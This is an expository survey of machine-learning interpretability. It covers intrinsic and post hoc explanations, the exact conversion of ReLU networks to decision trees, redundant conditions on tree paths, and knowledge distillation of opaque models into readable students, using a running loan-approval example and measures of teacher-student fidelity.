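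Other researchers tested attention by looking for different weights that go with the same predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models that imitated an original model's predictions but gave different explanations. But two models can reach the same answers in different ways, and each model's weights might describe it correctly. The mixing of words applies within a single model, so it is a more serious objection to attention.

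#### Chains of thought

Calderon and Reichart classify chains of thought as intrinsic, while accepting that an opaque network generates them. Most language models generate each token from all the earlier ones, so reasoning that comes before the answer is part of the input to the answer. However, the question is also part of that input, so a model may compute the answer directly from the question and generate reasoning that doesn't affect it. Researchers can test a particular case by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

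This is why the table has "partly" under causal position. The order of the answer and the explanation also matters. Calderon and Reichart also list systems that predict first and explain afterwards as intrinsic. If such a system writes one token at a time, the explanation cannot have affected the answer, so it fails the causal position criterion entirely.

Chains of thought fail the guarantee test because ordinary training does not tie the text to the computation. Guide Labs reports the same failure of agreement for probes, sparse autoencoders and gradients. SHAP and similar methods more often fail on validity because they use artificial inputs. Guide Labs accepts that all these methods can sometimes give correct explanations, but objects that ordinary training does nothing to ensure this.

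### Why form settles so little

A decision tree and a neural network look like opposite cases, but some networks can be rewritten exactly as trees. This works for networks that use ReLU, a function that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A small network of this kind can reproduce the lender's table:

z = max(0, income + debt − 1)

probability = 0.50 + 0.40 × income − 0.40 × debt + 0.30 × z

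Only applicants with high income and high debt make z positive. (Two more neurons can pass income and debt through unchanged, since neither is ever negative.) Once we know whether z is positive, the rest of the network is a weighted sum. The whole network is therefore equivalent to a tree with one condition and two leaves:

- If income + debt is greater than 1, the probability is 0.20 + 0.70 × income − 0.10 × debt.
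- Otherwise, the probability is 0.50 + 0.40 × income − 0.40 × debt.

The tree gives all four of the lender's probabilities, and its condition is the point where the network's neuron switches on, so it preserves more of the network than its outputs. It is a multivariate tree because its condition tests two features together. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent multivariate tree.

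These trees can become enormous. Twenty neurons that can each be on or off have more than a million combinations, although many may be impossible. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that leaves out the impossible branches. For a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the network. But the exponent in the bound rises with the number of inputs and layers, so the method suits small controllers much better than language models.

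Chang and colleagues made trees from networks that drive a simulated car up a hill or balance a pole on a cart. Each conversion took less than a minute. A program that checks whether a controller always reaches its goal ran up to 21 times faster on the trees for the car and up to twice as fast on those for the pole. The trees were meant for this program, while the original networks would still do the steering and balancing.

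People benefit less directly from converting a network into a decision tree. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) extended exact conversion to convolutional and recurrent networks, but they warn that the trees may be too complex to understand. They therefore use the tree to calculate each feature's importance and give people that summary. Where the correct importances were known, their method matched them, while common methods such as LIME and SHAP did not. They acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that such comparisons may favour one of them. Conversion on image tasks can also still take too much time or memory. Decision trees are a family of models classed as intrinsically interpretable, but users of these trees still needed something like a post hoc explanation.

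#### Conditions that a tree does not need

Short trees have a milder version of this problem. The usual explanation of a tree's decision is the path the input follows, but some conditions on the path may be unnecessary. In the lender's tree, an applicant with high income and low debt follows the path "high income, then low debt", but either condition alone would have guaranteed approval. Only the refusal of applicants with low income and high debt depends on both conditions.

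Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, found a path with an unneeded condition in a tree made with a commercial package for optimal decision trees. The tree predicts whether someone will play tennis. The path for a humid, overcast day includes both conditions, but the tree predicts play on every overcast day, whatever the humidity. They also constructed a family of cases in which the number of unneeded conditions on a path can grow without limit. Suppose a model answers yes if features 1 and 2 are both present, or 3 and 4, or 5 and 6, and so on. Some paths through its tree test every feature, even though a single pair is enough to guarantee the answer. Removing any node would make the tree less accurate, so the unneeded conditions don't come from a fault in how someone built it.

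Redundant conditions were also common in trees that standard software learned from public datasets. In some of these trees, up to 98% of possible inputs followed a path with at least one unnecessary condition. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found redundant conditions even in textbook examples and in trees with a provably optimal balance of size and accuracy. They conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees should not count as interpretable.

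That conclusion is too strong for most purposes. A redundant path is still a true account of what the tree did, and fast algorithms can remove the unnecessary conditions. But the extra conditions can do harm, because a doctor who reads a long path may concentrate on symptoms that made no difference to the diagnosis. Removing them is also a separate step after training, so the shortest explanation of an intrinsically interpretable model may be post hoc by timing.

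### Objections to the distinction

Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, argues that the distinction between intrinsic and post hoc methods is "inherently problematic". Søgaard compared ten classifications of explanation methods. Six methods appeared in more than one classification, and four of the six received conflicting labels, though some conflicts were about whether a method was local or global.

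Part of the trouble is that "post hoc" usually means after a prediction for a local method, but after training for a global one. Timing can also be a matter of degree. If researchers train a probe with the network during the last pass through the training data, it is hard to say whether the probe came after training. TracIn, which estimates how individual training examples influenced a model, uses copies of the model saved at several points during training.

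Søgaard would replace the distinction with one between methods that only run the network forwards, from input to output, and methods that also work backwards from the output. This is easier to apply, but it groups attention weights, which are part of the network's computation, with LIME, which only imitates it. Causal position deals with Søgaard's examples better, because the network does not use the probe or TracIn's estimates to produce its output. Both are therefore post hoc, no matter when the calculation took place.

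The causal position test has its own weakness, which is that it depends on first deciding which parts of a network are readable, since changing any active part can change the output. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job, many ordinary networks could pass, even though nobody designed them to be understood. Gao and colleagues also describe intrinsic interpretability as something designers build into a model, and these networks would fail by that standard.

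#### Checking claims of interpretability

Jacovi and Goldberg object that researchers often assume an explanation is faithful because it comes from an inherently interpretable model. They regard inherent interpretability as "a claim until proven otherwise", and want such models to be tested in the same way as post hoc methods. One test is erasure, which checks that removing the words an explanation marks as important changes the prediction, and that removing the words it marks as unimportant does not.

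Attention is their example of a claim that was later challenged. In the 2024 paper, Madsen and colleagues add the example of neural module networks, which answer a question by writing a small program such as "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest". The program is readable, but a separate black-box network carries out each step, and there is little guarantee that the network used for the "filter" step filters the numbers.

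Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. The guarantee test meets their demands fairly well, because researchers can measure its conditions, and its tolerance and coverage threshold allow for degrees. Interpretation is the hardest condition to check, and Guide Labs' own study of concept names did not test it on the trained model.

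#### Methods that fit neither category

Madsen and colleagues (2024) question whether two categories are enough and describe three more. In each, developers train what would otherwise be a black-box model so that people can explain it.

In the first, the model learns to make an explanation method faithful. For example, one network might select the important words in a text and a second network predict from those words alone. This can go wrong if the first network encodes the answer in which words it selects. It could select an application's first word to signal approval and its last word to signal refusal, and the second network would learn the code. Training the two networks separately can prevent this.

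In the second, developers make faithfulness easy to measure. They add texts with missing words to the training data, so the erasure test no longer relies on unfamiliar inputs. A search algorithm can then look for the explanation that scores best. Researchers have done this with the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2 without changing either model's architecture.

The third category is self-explaining models, which produce an answer and an explanation of it. Chatbots are the most common example. Madsen and colleagues find little evidence that their explanations are faithful. People trained these models on explanations that looked good to human readers, who had no special insight into the models' computation.

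The criteria of timing and guarantee conflict for models trained to handle missing words. A separate algorithm finds the explanation after training, so it is post hoc by timing, but the erasure test is valid because of how the model was trained. The 2024 paper puts these models outside both traditional categories. The Guide Labs paper, which Andreas Madsen also co-wrote, cites the same method as an example of inherent interpretability for questions about input words. The two papers describe the same mechanism and differ only in what they call it.

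#### Transparency without comprehension

Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a model, because someone still has to draw the right conclusions from what they see. Neither causal position nor the guarantee test addresses this problem. They cite a study in which people looking at a decision tree tended to pick the feature at the top as the most important, which is not always correct. The lender could rebuild its tree to test debt first without changing any applicant's probability. Readers who made this mistake would then name debt as the most important feature, although income has the larger average effect.

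Part of the remedy is to fit the explanation to the reader. Sokol and Vogt think post hoc methods have an advantage here, because a separate method can produce whatever kind of explanation its audience needs, while an intrinsically interpretable model comes with one form of explanation, usually chosen by engineers who already understand it. A program that extracts short rules from a large tree can help readers without misrepresenting the tree, as long as the rules come from the tree itself.

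Guide Labs' condition of interpretation requires descriptions that are valid for people, but the Guide Labs paper defines a concept as something that a domain expert, given enough context, can recognise in a text. A model could therefore meet all five conditions and still be incomprehensible to a non-specialist, such as an applicant whose loan it refused.

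## How a readable student is trained from an opaque teacher

Distillation uses a black box to train a second model that people may be able to read. Some researchers developed it to understand neural networks, and others to make large models cheaper to run.

### From tree extraction to distillation

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate a trained neural network. Ordinary tree algorithms have few cases left for choosing the lowest conditions, because each condition divides the training data. TREPAN avoids this shortage because it has the network label as many new cases as it needs. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each condition, generating cases that met the conditions higher up the path when there were too few real ones. It always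 extended the tree where that could most reduce disagreement with the network, and it stopped at 15 conditions to keep the tree readable.

On all four tasks, the trees TREPAN extracted from the networks were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the data. For heart disease, the network scored 84.5%, TREPAN's tree 81.8% and C4.5's tree 71.0%. For finding protein-coding regions in DNA, C4.5's tree had 155 conditions and scored 90.3%, while TREPAN's had 10 and scored 91.4%. TREPAN's conditions were more complicated, since one could require, for example, any two of three facts to be true, but its tree had only 36 facts even when each was counted separately.

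Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed ensembles, which are groups of models that predict together, into single models small and fast enough for devices such as hearing aids. They were not trying to make the models readable. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the idea further and called it distillation. Their students were also neural networks, as hard to read as their teachers, but the training method works for readable students too.

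### The procedure

Distilling a black box into a readable model takes five steps:

1. Train the teacher on the original data, with no restriction on its form.
2. Choose inputs for the teacher to label. They can be the original training cases, other real cases whose true answers nobody knows, or invented cases.
3. Run the teacher on these inputs and record its outputs.
4. Choose a readable form for the student, such as a shallow tree or an additive model, and limit its size.
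5. Fit the student to the recorded outputs, sometimes together with the true answers.

The teacher's outputs in step 3 can be hard targets, which give only its chosen answer, or soft targets, which give its probability for every possible answer. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) gives the example of a picture that a network labels "dog". The soft targets might be 0.9 for dog, 0.1 for cat, one in a million for cow and one in a billion for car. From these, unlike from the hard target, the student can learn that this dog looks somewhat like a cat and hardly at all like a car. In the lender's case, the hard target "approve" would be the same for applicants with probabilities of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90.

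### Temperature and the loss

When a teacher is very confident, most of its soft targets are so close to zero that they barely affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues deal with this by softening the probabilities. A classifying network first computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. It then turns the logits z into probabilities q:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

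T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 to which the teacher gives a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. Ignoring the other seven digits, the soft targets would change as follows:

| Temperature | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
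| 1 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 5 | 0.927 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.539 | 0.270 | 0.191 |

At a temperature of 5, a 3 is about four times as probable as a 7, so the student can easily learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. At a temperature of 20, a 3 is only about 1.4 times as probable as a 7, because raising the temperature brings all three probabilities closer together.

The student's training then minimises a weighted average of two errors, one measured against the teacher and one against the true answers:

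loss = α × T² × H(p, q) + (1 − α) × H(y, q′)

Here p is the teacher's soft targets and q is the student's probabilities, both at the raised temperature T. The true answer is y, and q′ is the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1, which the student also uses after training. H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which for a given p is smallest when q equals p. Raising the temperature reduces the soft targets' influence on training by a factor of about T², so multiplying their error by T² restores it. The constant α sets the balance between the two errors. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when they gave the true answers a much lower weight than the soft targets.

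At very high temperatures, minimising the first error amounts to minimising the squared differences between the student's logits and the teacher's. At lower temperatures, the teacher's most negative logits, which may be noise, have little effect on the student. In one experiment, students with at least 300 units in each layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but those with 30 did best between 2.5 and 4. Readable students are also small, so a moderate temperature may suit them, but the experiment tested only neural networks.

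Standard decision-tree algorithms cannot minimise this loss directly, because they choose one condition at a time instead of gradually adjusting parameters. Liu and colleagues therefore fitted an ordinary tree to the teacher's logits. Each leaf holds the average logits of the cases that reach it, and the formula for q converts these averages into probabilities. On handwritten digits and Connect Four positions, these trees were about 1 to 5% more accurate than trees of the same depth trained on the true answers.

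### Why a teacher helps a student that overfits

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data that do not hold for new cases. Deep trees overfit especially easily. A tree with eight levels of conditions can have 256 leaves, so the lender's 400 old loans would average fewer than two per leaf. If the lender's network labelled a million applicants, there would be about 3,900 per leaf.

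Soft targets help even without extra cases. Suppose only ten of the lender's old loans went to borrowers with low income and low debt, and their true repayment rate is 0.50. A tree trained on the outcomes would estimate the rate from those ten loans. There is a 38% chance that four or fewer were repaid, which would put the estimate at 0.40 or less and lead the lender to wrongly refuse the whole group. If the teacher's probability for this group is 0.50, the student can learn the right rate from a single applicant labelled by the teacher.

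This only helps if the teacher's estimate is better than one based on the ten loans alone. It often is, because a network can use what it learned from similar applicants, and an ensemble averages out its members' random errors. But if the teacher has memorised the ten outcomes, the student will copy its mistake.

Hinton and colleagues measured the benefit of soft targets on a speech recogniser with 85 million parameters. Trained on the true answers for 3% of the data, it overfitted badly and never labelled more than 44.5% of test frames (short slices of sound) correctly. Trained on the same 3% with soft targets from a model that had seen all the data, it reached 57.0%, compared with 58.9% for the model trained on everything. In another test, they removed every 3 from a student's training digits. After they corrected one number that had made the student predict "3" too rarely, it recognised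 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned to recognise them from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits.

Soft targets become less useful as they get closer to hard targets. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out that this begins to happen when the teacher is very accurate and very confident. Raising the temperature can recover some of the lost detail if the teacher's small probabilities are informative.

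Labelling more cases has limits too. TREPAN generates cases by drawing each feature's value separately from its range in the training data, so, like SHAP, it can produce impossible applicants. Part of the tree then imitates the network's behaviour on those applicants. More data also cannot help a student represent something that its form rules out.

### An additive student for the lender

Suppose the lender's model is a network that outputs the four probabilities in the original table, and the lender wants an additive student with one term for income and one for debt. High income raises the teacher's probability by 0.40 when debt is low and by 0.70 when debt is high. If the four groups are equally common among the chosen inputs, the least-squares student uses the average, 0.55. For high debt it likewise uses the average of −0.40 and −0.10:

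probability = 0.425 + 0.55 × income − 0.25 × debt

| Income | Debt | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.50 | 0.425 |
| Low | High | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| High | Low | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| High | High | 0.80 | 0.725 |

Labelling another million applicants in the same proportions would give exactly the same student. Its errors come from the missing interaction. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) explain in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* that an additive student spreads as much of each interaction as it can over the single-feature terms and loses the rest. The closest additive match to the lender's interaction, 0.30 × income × debt, is 0.15 × income + 0.15 × debt − 0.075. Adding this to the other terms of the exact formula changes the coefficients from 0.40 and −0.40 to 0.55 and −0.25, and the constant from 0.50 to 0.425. This leaves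 the error of 0.075 in each group.

The choice of inputs also affects the student. If seven in ten inputs had low income and low debt, and each of the other groups made up one in ten, the student would fit the common group more closely. Its probability for that group would rise from 0.425 to 0.486, above the lender's cut-off of 0.45. Two students of the same form, trained from the same teacher, would therefore produce different decisions for low-income applicants with low debt.

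Tan and colleagues fitted additive students to the logits of networks trained on tables of data, using flexible curves instead of fixed weights. On the lender's table, a student fitted to logits gives probabilities of about 0.41, 0.14, 0.93 and 0.74, so it also refuses the first group. To check that such curves reflect the teacher, Tan and colleagues trained networks on pneumonia records in which experts had grouped measurements such as breathing rate into a few ranges. The students received the ungrouped measurements and the networks' outputs. Their curves still showed steps at the boundaries of the ranges, which the students could only have learned from the teacher.

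### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, returned to Craven and Shavlik's aim with a tree that could be trained like a neural network. An ordinary tree sends each input either left or right at every condition. A soft tree gives each direction a probability. At each branching point, or node, it multiplies every input feature by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through an S-shaped function σ:

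probability of going right = σ(β × (x·w + b))

The weights w are called a filter, and b is a constant. A larger β makes the decisions sharper. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. The chance of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path.

Frosst and Hinton chose the size of the tree in advance and trained all the filters and leaves together. For each case, training minimises the cross-entropy between the target and every leaf, weighted by the chance of reaching that leaf:

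loss = −Σ P(leaf) × Σ tₖ log Qₖ(leaf)

Here tₖ is the target probability for answer k, and Qₖ is the leaf's probability for that answer. (The paper's formula has an extra logarithm in front of the outer sum, which must be a slip because the sum is never positive.) The targets combined the true answers with the network's predictions.

Training with this loss alone often produced poor trees, in which some nodes sent nearly every case down the same branch and then stopped improving. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven splits. They halved the penalty at each level down the tree, because uneven splits may be appropriate near the bottom.

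The finished tree predicts using only the leaf with the highest chance of being reached. Averaging all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but explaining a prediction would then require every filter in the tree instead of only those on the path to one leaf.

| Data | Tree trained on true answers | Distilled tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
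| Connect Four (who wins) | 78.63% | 80.60% | Not reported |
| Letter (printed capitals) | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

On MNIST, distillation closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and its teacher, but the distilled tree still made about four times as many mistakes as the teacher (3.24% against 0.79%). On the Letter data, distillation closed only about a sixth of the gap. Distillation improved the trees in all three cases, but where the teacher's accuracy is known, much of the gap remained.

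These trees are also less readable than the lender's. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a path through a tree of depth 8 passes eight filters, so the explanation of a single prediction contains 6,272 weights. Viewing each filter as a picture helps. In a smaller tree, a filter that separated 3s from 8s detected ink in the two places that would close up a 3. In Connect Four, the first filter separated games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. The Letter data consist of numerical measurements, so filters trained on them can't be viewed as pictures.

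### Students of newer teachers

Researchers still distil networks into trees. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a tree with 100 leaves to imitate a teacher network that had learned by trial and error how to reconfigure a power grid. The tree's first split depends on which of a substation's connecting bars a piece of equipment is attached to, something an engineer can check. The tree chose the same action as the teacher in 78.3% of test situations, and the two almost always agreed on a shortlist of three. A random forest with 190,628 nodes, which is harder to read, matched the teacher's first choice only 63.3% of the time.

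In control tasks, unlike loan decisions, each action affects which situation comes next. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) explains that a student can make one small mistake, end up somewhere the teacher never went, and do worse from then on. If the student errs in a share ε of the teacher's situations, its total loss can exceed the teacher's by as much as T² × ε, where T is now the number of steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that is 100, which is the worst possible total if the loss at each step is at most 1. Imitating the teacher well on average therefore doesn't guarantee good performance.

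One remedy is to let the student act, record what the teacher would have done in the situations the student reached, and train again. Li and colleagues instead used only recordings of the teacher, because the extra situations can fill the tree with rules for cases the teacher would never reach. They weighted each mistake by the teacher's estimate of how much future reward it would lose, so harmless differences from the teacher counted for little.

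#### Language models as teachers

*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) describes a tree that learns from a language model while both are in use. The language model supervises another system and decides how that system should recover from problems. At first the model handles every problem report, and the tree stores its answers as short rules. When a later answer contradicts a rule, the tree splits the rule at the first feature on which the two reports differ. A rule can replace the model only after the model has confirmed it in more than one episode, and reports that keep producing contradictions always go back to the model. The rules use the same thresholds as the model's instructions, which makes the printed tree easier to audit.

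Other methods use language models to suggest rules. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) uses a language model to propose individual rules for a table with few labelled examples, and a statistical method to arrange the rules into a tree. Asking a language model for the whole tree often gave unstable results. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) describes CLIPPER, an algorithm that has language models write short programs to classify cases and combines this approach with older methods of learning rules. With CLIPPER, an inexpensive model did about as well as general-purpose agents built on the strongest models, at a fraction of the cost.

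Both papers call this distillation, but it differs from the five steps because the data help decide which rules are kept, and the student does not have to match the language model's answers. That protects the student from some of the teacher's mistakes, but not all, because a rule the language model never proposes cannot be chosen. *From Prompts to Trees* acknowledges that its trees can inherit the language model's biases and may be inaccurate on subjects the language model knows little about.

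#### Borrowing interactions from a tabular model

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents TabDistill, a similar method that addresses the lender's problem of finding the right interaction. It uses TabPFN, a large network that was trained on many artificial tables and can make predictions for a new table without further training. TabDistill hides different combinations of features and records how TabPFN's predictions change. From this it estimates which groups of two or three features interact, and adds the most frequent ones to an additive model, which then learns from the true answers. If this worked on the lender's data, it would pick out income and debt, and the resulting model could match the table exactly.

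Jia and colleagues tested TabDistill on 79 small datasets, comparing nine ways of choosing interactions and ranking them by how well the final models predicted. TabDistill's average rank was 3.52 for predicting numbers and 3.05 for predicting categories, while the standard method, which considers only pairs, averaged 4.64 and 3.81. In a separate comparison of six models on a collection of regression datasets, an additive model with four TabDistill interactions had an average rank of 2.26, behind TabPFN (1.63) but ahead of XGBoost (3.30), a widely used black box. Ranks do not show how large the differences were, and every dataset had fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features. But the result fits Rudin's view that readable models can compete with black boxes on structured data, and here a black box helped to find the readable model.

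#### Rules from inside a language model

Text is harder because single words make poor features. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes its features from inside the teacher, a small language model trained for one task such as detecting spam or sarcasm. It translates the teacher's hidden states into words from the teacher's vocabulary and treats the highest-scoring words as active. These words need not appear in the text; for one negative comment, "worse" and "amazing" were both active although the comment contained neither. J-Miner selects the words whose activity differs most between the teacher's two answers, then uses them to fit a weighted sum or a short logical rule to the teacher's predictions.

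Across six tasks, a rule with one such word matched 76.7% of the teacher's decisions on average, and a rule with 16 words matched 88.8%. Always giving the teacher's most common answer would have matched 50 to 57%, depending on the task. On the five tasks where the comparison was possible, J-Miner's rules did 19 percentage points better on average than rules of the same size based on words in the text.

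These rules need the teacher's hidden states, so at first they could not run without the teacher. The researchers therefore trained a separate network with 33 million parameters to predict from the text which words would be active. The rules are still readable, but the network that supplies their inputs is a black box. With this network, the rules matched the teacher in 91.1% of cases, more often than before. Training the network to reproduce the teacher's verdicts as well raised the match to 93.3%, but did not make its predictions of active words more accurate. This resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck, since the predicted words seem to carry information about the verdict beyond what their names describe.

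### When distillation is provably efficient

Most of these methods treat the teacher as a source of labels, but someone who owns the teacher can also examine its internals. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, shows that this can make distillation much easier. The theory defines successful distillation by how often the two models disagree. Given a teacher f and random inputs, an algorithm must find a student g of the chosen form such that

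P[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. This adapts a standard definition of learning from examples, "probably approximately correct" learning. The difference is that a learner sees only the correct labels for its examples, while a distillation algorithm has the whole teacher, including its weights.

Learning a decision tree from examples is hard. The fastest known method takes a number of steps that grows roughly as d to the power log s, where d is the number of yes-or-no features and s is the number of nodes in the tree. Choosing inputs and running the teacher on them does not solve the problem in general either. Boix-Adserà proves that using the teacher network's activations can reduce this to polynomial time if the network already computes the same function as some small tree and its activations represent the steps of that tree in a simple way.

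The steps are the combinations of conditions along each path. For the lender's tree, they include "low income" and "low income and high debt". Each combination must have a weighted sum of the network's activations that equals 1 when the combination holds and 0 otherwise, and the weights must not be too large. This requirement is a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent meaningful features as weighted sums of activations.

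The algorithm has two phases. In the first, it starts with single conditions and uses a probe to test whether the activations represent each one. It adds another condition to those that pass, tests the resulting combinations, and repeats this up to the depth of the tree. The search stays manageable because a network can represent only a limited number of these combinations with small weights. In the second phase, the algorithm assembles the surviving combinations into the tree that agrees best with the network's outputs. This phase matters because a probe can find information that the network does not use.

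If every input is equally likely, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree, the number of activations and the bounds on their size and on the weights. For other input distributions, it also grows with 2 to the power of the tree's depth, so the method suits shallow trees.

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks that had learned random trees with 100 features. For trees of depth 5, a thorough search used about 540,000 of 2.5 billion possible probes. It recovered four of the five trees essentially perfectly, and its version of the fifth gave the right answer for 97% of inputs. A matching tree was known to exist for each network because a tree had generated the training data. The experiments do not show that networks trained on loan data or medical records contain such a tree.

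Another theorem shows that if students of the chosen form can match every possible teacher as closely as desired, distillation needs only about log(1/δ) / ε unlabelled examples, where ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed chance of failure. This holds however complicated the models are. For an error of 1% and a 99% chance of success, that is a few hundred examples, up to a constant factor. The theorem does not bound the computation time.

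It also does not cover the lender's additive student, because no additive model can match the teacher. Boix-Adserà shows that finding the best available imitation instead can take far more examples, and that for some families of models no finite number is enough.

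## How closely a student matches its teacher

Boix-Adserà's theory measures a student's fidelity by how often its decisions differ from its teacher's. Another common measure compares the two models' scores. The two measures give very different impressions of the lender's additive student.

### Agreement and explained variance

Agreement is the share of inputs on which the student and the teacher make the same decision. With the lender's cut-off of 0.45, the additive student matches the teacher on three of the four groups, so agreement is 75%. The two models differ on applicants with low income and low debt, whose probability is 0.425 under the student (a refusal) and 0.50 under the teacher (an approval).

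The second measure is the share of variance explained, or R². Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Black-Box Travel Mode Choice Model for Behavioral Interpretation*, define it as

R² = 1 − Σ (tᵢ − sᵢ)² / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is the teacher's score for input i, sᵢ is the student's score and t̄ is the teacher's average score. An R² of 1 means that the scores match exactly. An R² of 0 means that the student does no better than giving everyone the teacher's average.

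The four scores from the lender's teacher average 0.575, and their squared distances from that average add up to 0.3875. The student is off by 0.075 for each group, so its squared errors add up to 0.0225. R² is then 1 − 0.0225/0.3875, or about 0.94, which means the student explains about 94% of the variance in the teacher's scores. Its decision still differs from the teacher's for one of the four groups.

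Agreement can also make a useless student look good. A student that gave every applicant 0.575 would approve everyone and have an R² of 0, but it would agree with the teacher on three of the four groups, just as the additive student does.

Both figures depend on the inputs used to calculate them. If seven in ten applicants had low income and low debt, the refitted student from the previous section would give that group 0.486 and agree with the teacher on every decision. Its R² would fall slightly, to about 0.93, because its errors for the three rarer groups would grow.

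### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy compares a model with what actually happened, and fidelity compares it with another model. In the lender's file of 400 old loans, the teacher's decisions are wrong for 90: it approves 80 borrowers who defaulted and refuses 10 who repaid. The additive student treats a quarter of the applicants differently, but half of those applicants repaid, so it is also wrong for 90 and both models are 77.5% accurate.

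Zhao and colleagues found that in real data, too, a student's fidelity and accuracy do not always rise together. They surveyed 1,163 people at the University of Michigan about whether they would switch to a proposed on-demand transit service. The teacher combined 500 decision trees, and the student was a single tree with at most ten leaves. The student's R² was only 0.30, and it predicted 73.3% of the answers correctly, compared with 86.6% for the teacher and 72.0% for a tree trained directly on the answers. When the researchers fitted a separate student for each of six income levels, the student for the third level had a higher R² than the student for the lowest (0.51 against 0.36) but was slightly less accurate (74.9% against 75.2%).

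The low R² matters because the researchers wanted to draw policy advice from the student. The tree trained on the answers predicted that only bus riders would switch. The student added a rule that drivers, cyclists and walkers would also switch if cycling took them more than 12.5 minutes and the new service took less than 16.5. That rule is useful to a planner if the teacher's predictions follow it, but a tree that explains 30% of the variance is weak evidence that they do. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear how high R² must be before people can trust what a student shows.

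In their 2018 work on additive students, Tan and colleagues measured fidelity and accuracy separately on five datasets. On the pneumonia records, an additive student and a global summary built from Shapley values predicted patients' outcomes about equally well, so accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer either as a description of the teacher network. The student matched the teacher more closely, with a typical error of 0.35 compared with 0.46 for the summary.

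### Why students fail to match their teachers

The best-known evidence on how closely a student matches its teacher comes from *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, in which Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled neural networks into other neural networks. In many of the experiments, the student had the same architecture as its teacher, so it was capable of copying the teacher perfectly.

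On an easy task, the student nearly matched its teacher, a small network trained on 200 examples of handwritten digits. With enough extra images, the two gave the same answer more than 99% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a student with the same architecture as its teacher stayed below 80% agreement on new images, even after the researchers added artificial images to its training set. With few of these added, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it had not fully copied the teacher's answers. As agreement rose, its accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

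Copying is more useful when the teacher is much better than the student would be alone. When the teacher was a group of three networks, the student's accuracy rose along with its agreement with the teacher, but a large gap between the two remained. With a group of five, the best of many training recipes reached only 86% agreement.

Even that figure may overstate how much the student learned from its teacher, since two accurate models will agree on most inputs even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. If one model is right 95% of the time and another 75%, they must agree on at least 70% of inputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a control student the same way from a different teacher. It often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did. Few reports of a student's fidelity include this control.

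The researchers then looked for the cause. Larger students did little better, and the problem also appeared with another kind of network, with a larger set of images and with film reviews. More varied training data helped a little. The main obstacle was optimisation, the process of adjusting the student's weights. In a simplified test, a student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training images, and training it almost 17 times as long raised this to 83%, although the teacher's own weights would have given perfect agreement. When they started the student a quarter of the way from random weights to the teacher's, it still settled on a worse solution, but from three-eighths of the way it reached nearly 100% agreement.

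Most readable students are limited instead by what their form can express. Least squares easily finds the single best fit for the lender's additive student, so the student's errors come entirely from its form. Decision trees can have both problems, because a small tree may be unable to express the teacher's rule, and an algorithm that adds one condition at a time may miss the best tree of that size.

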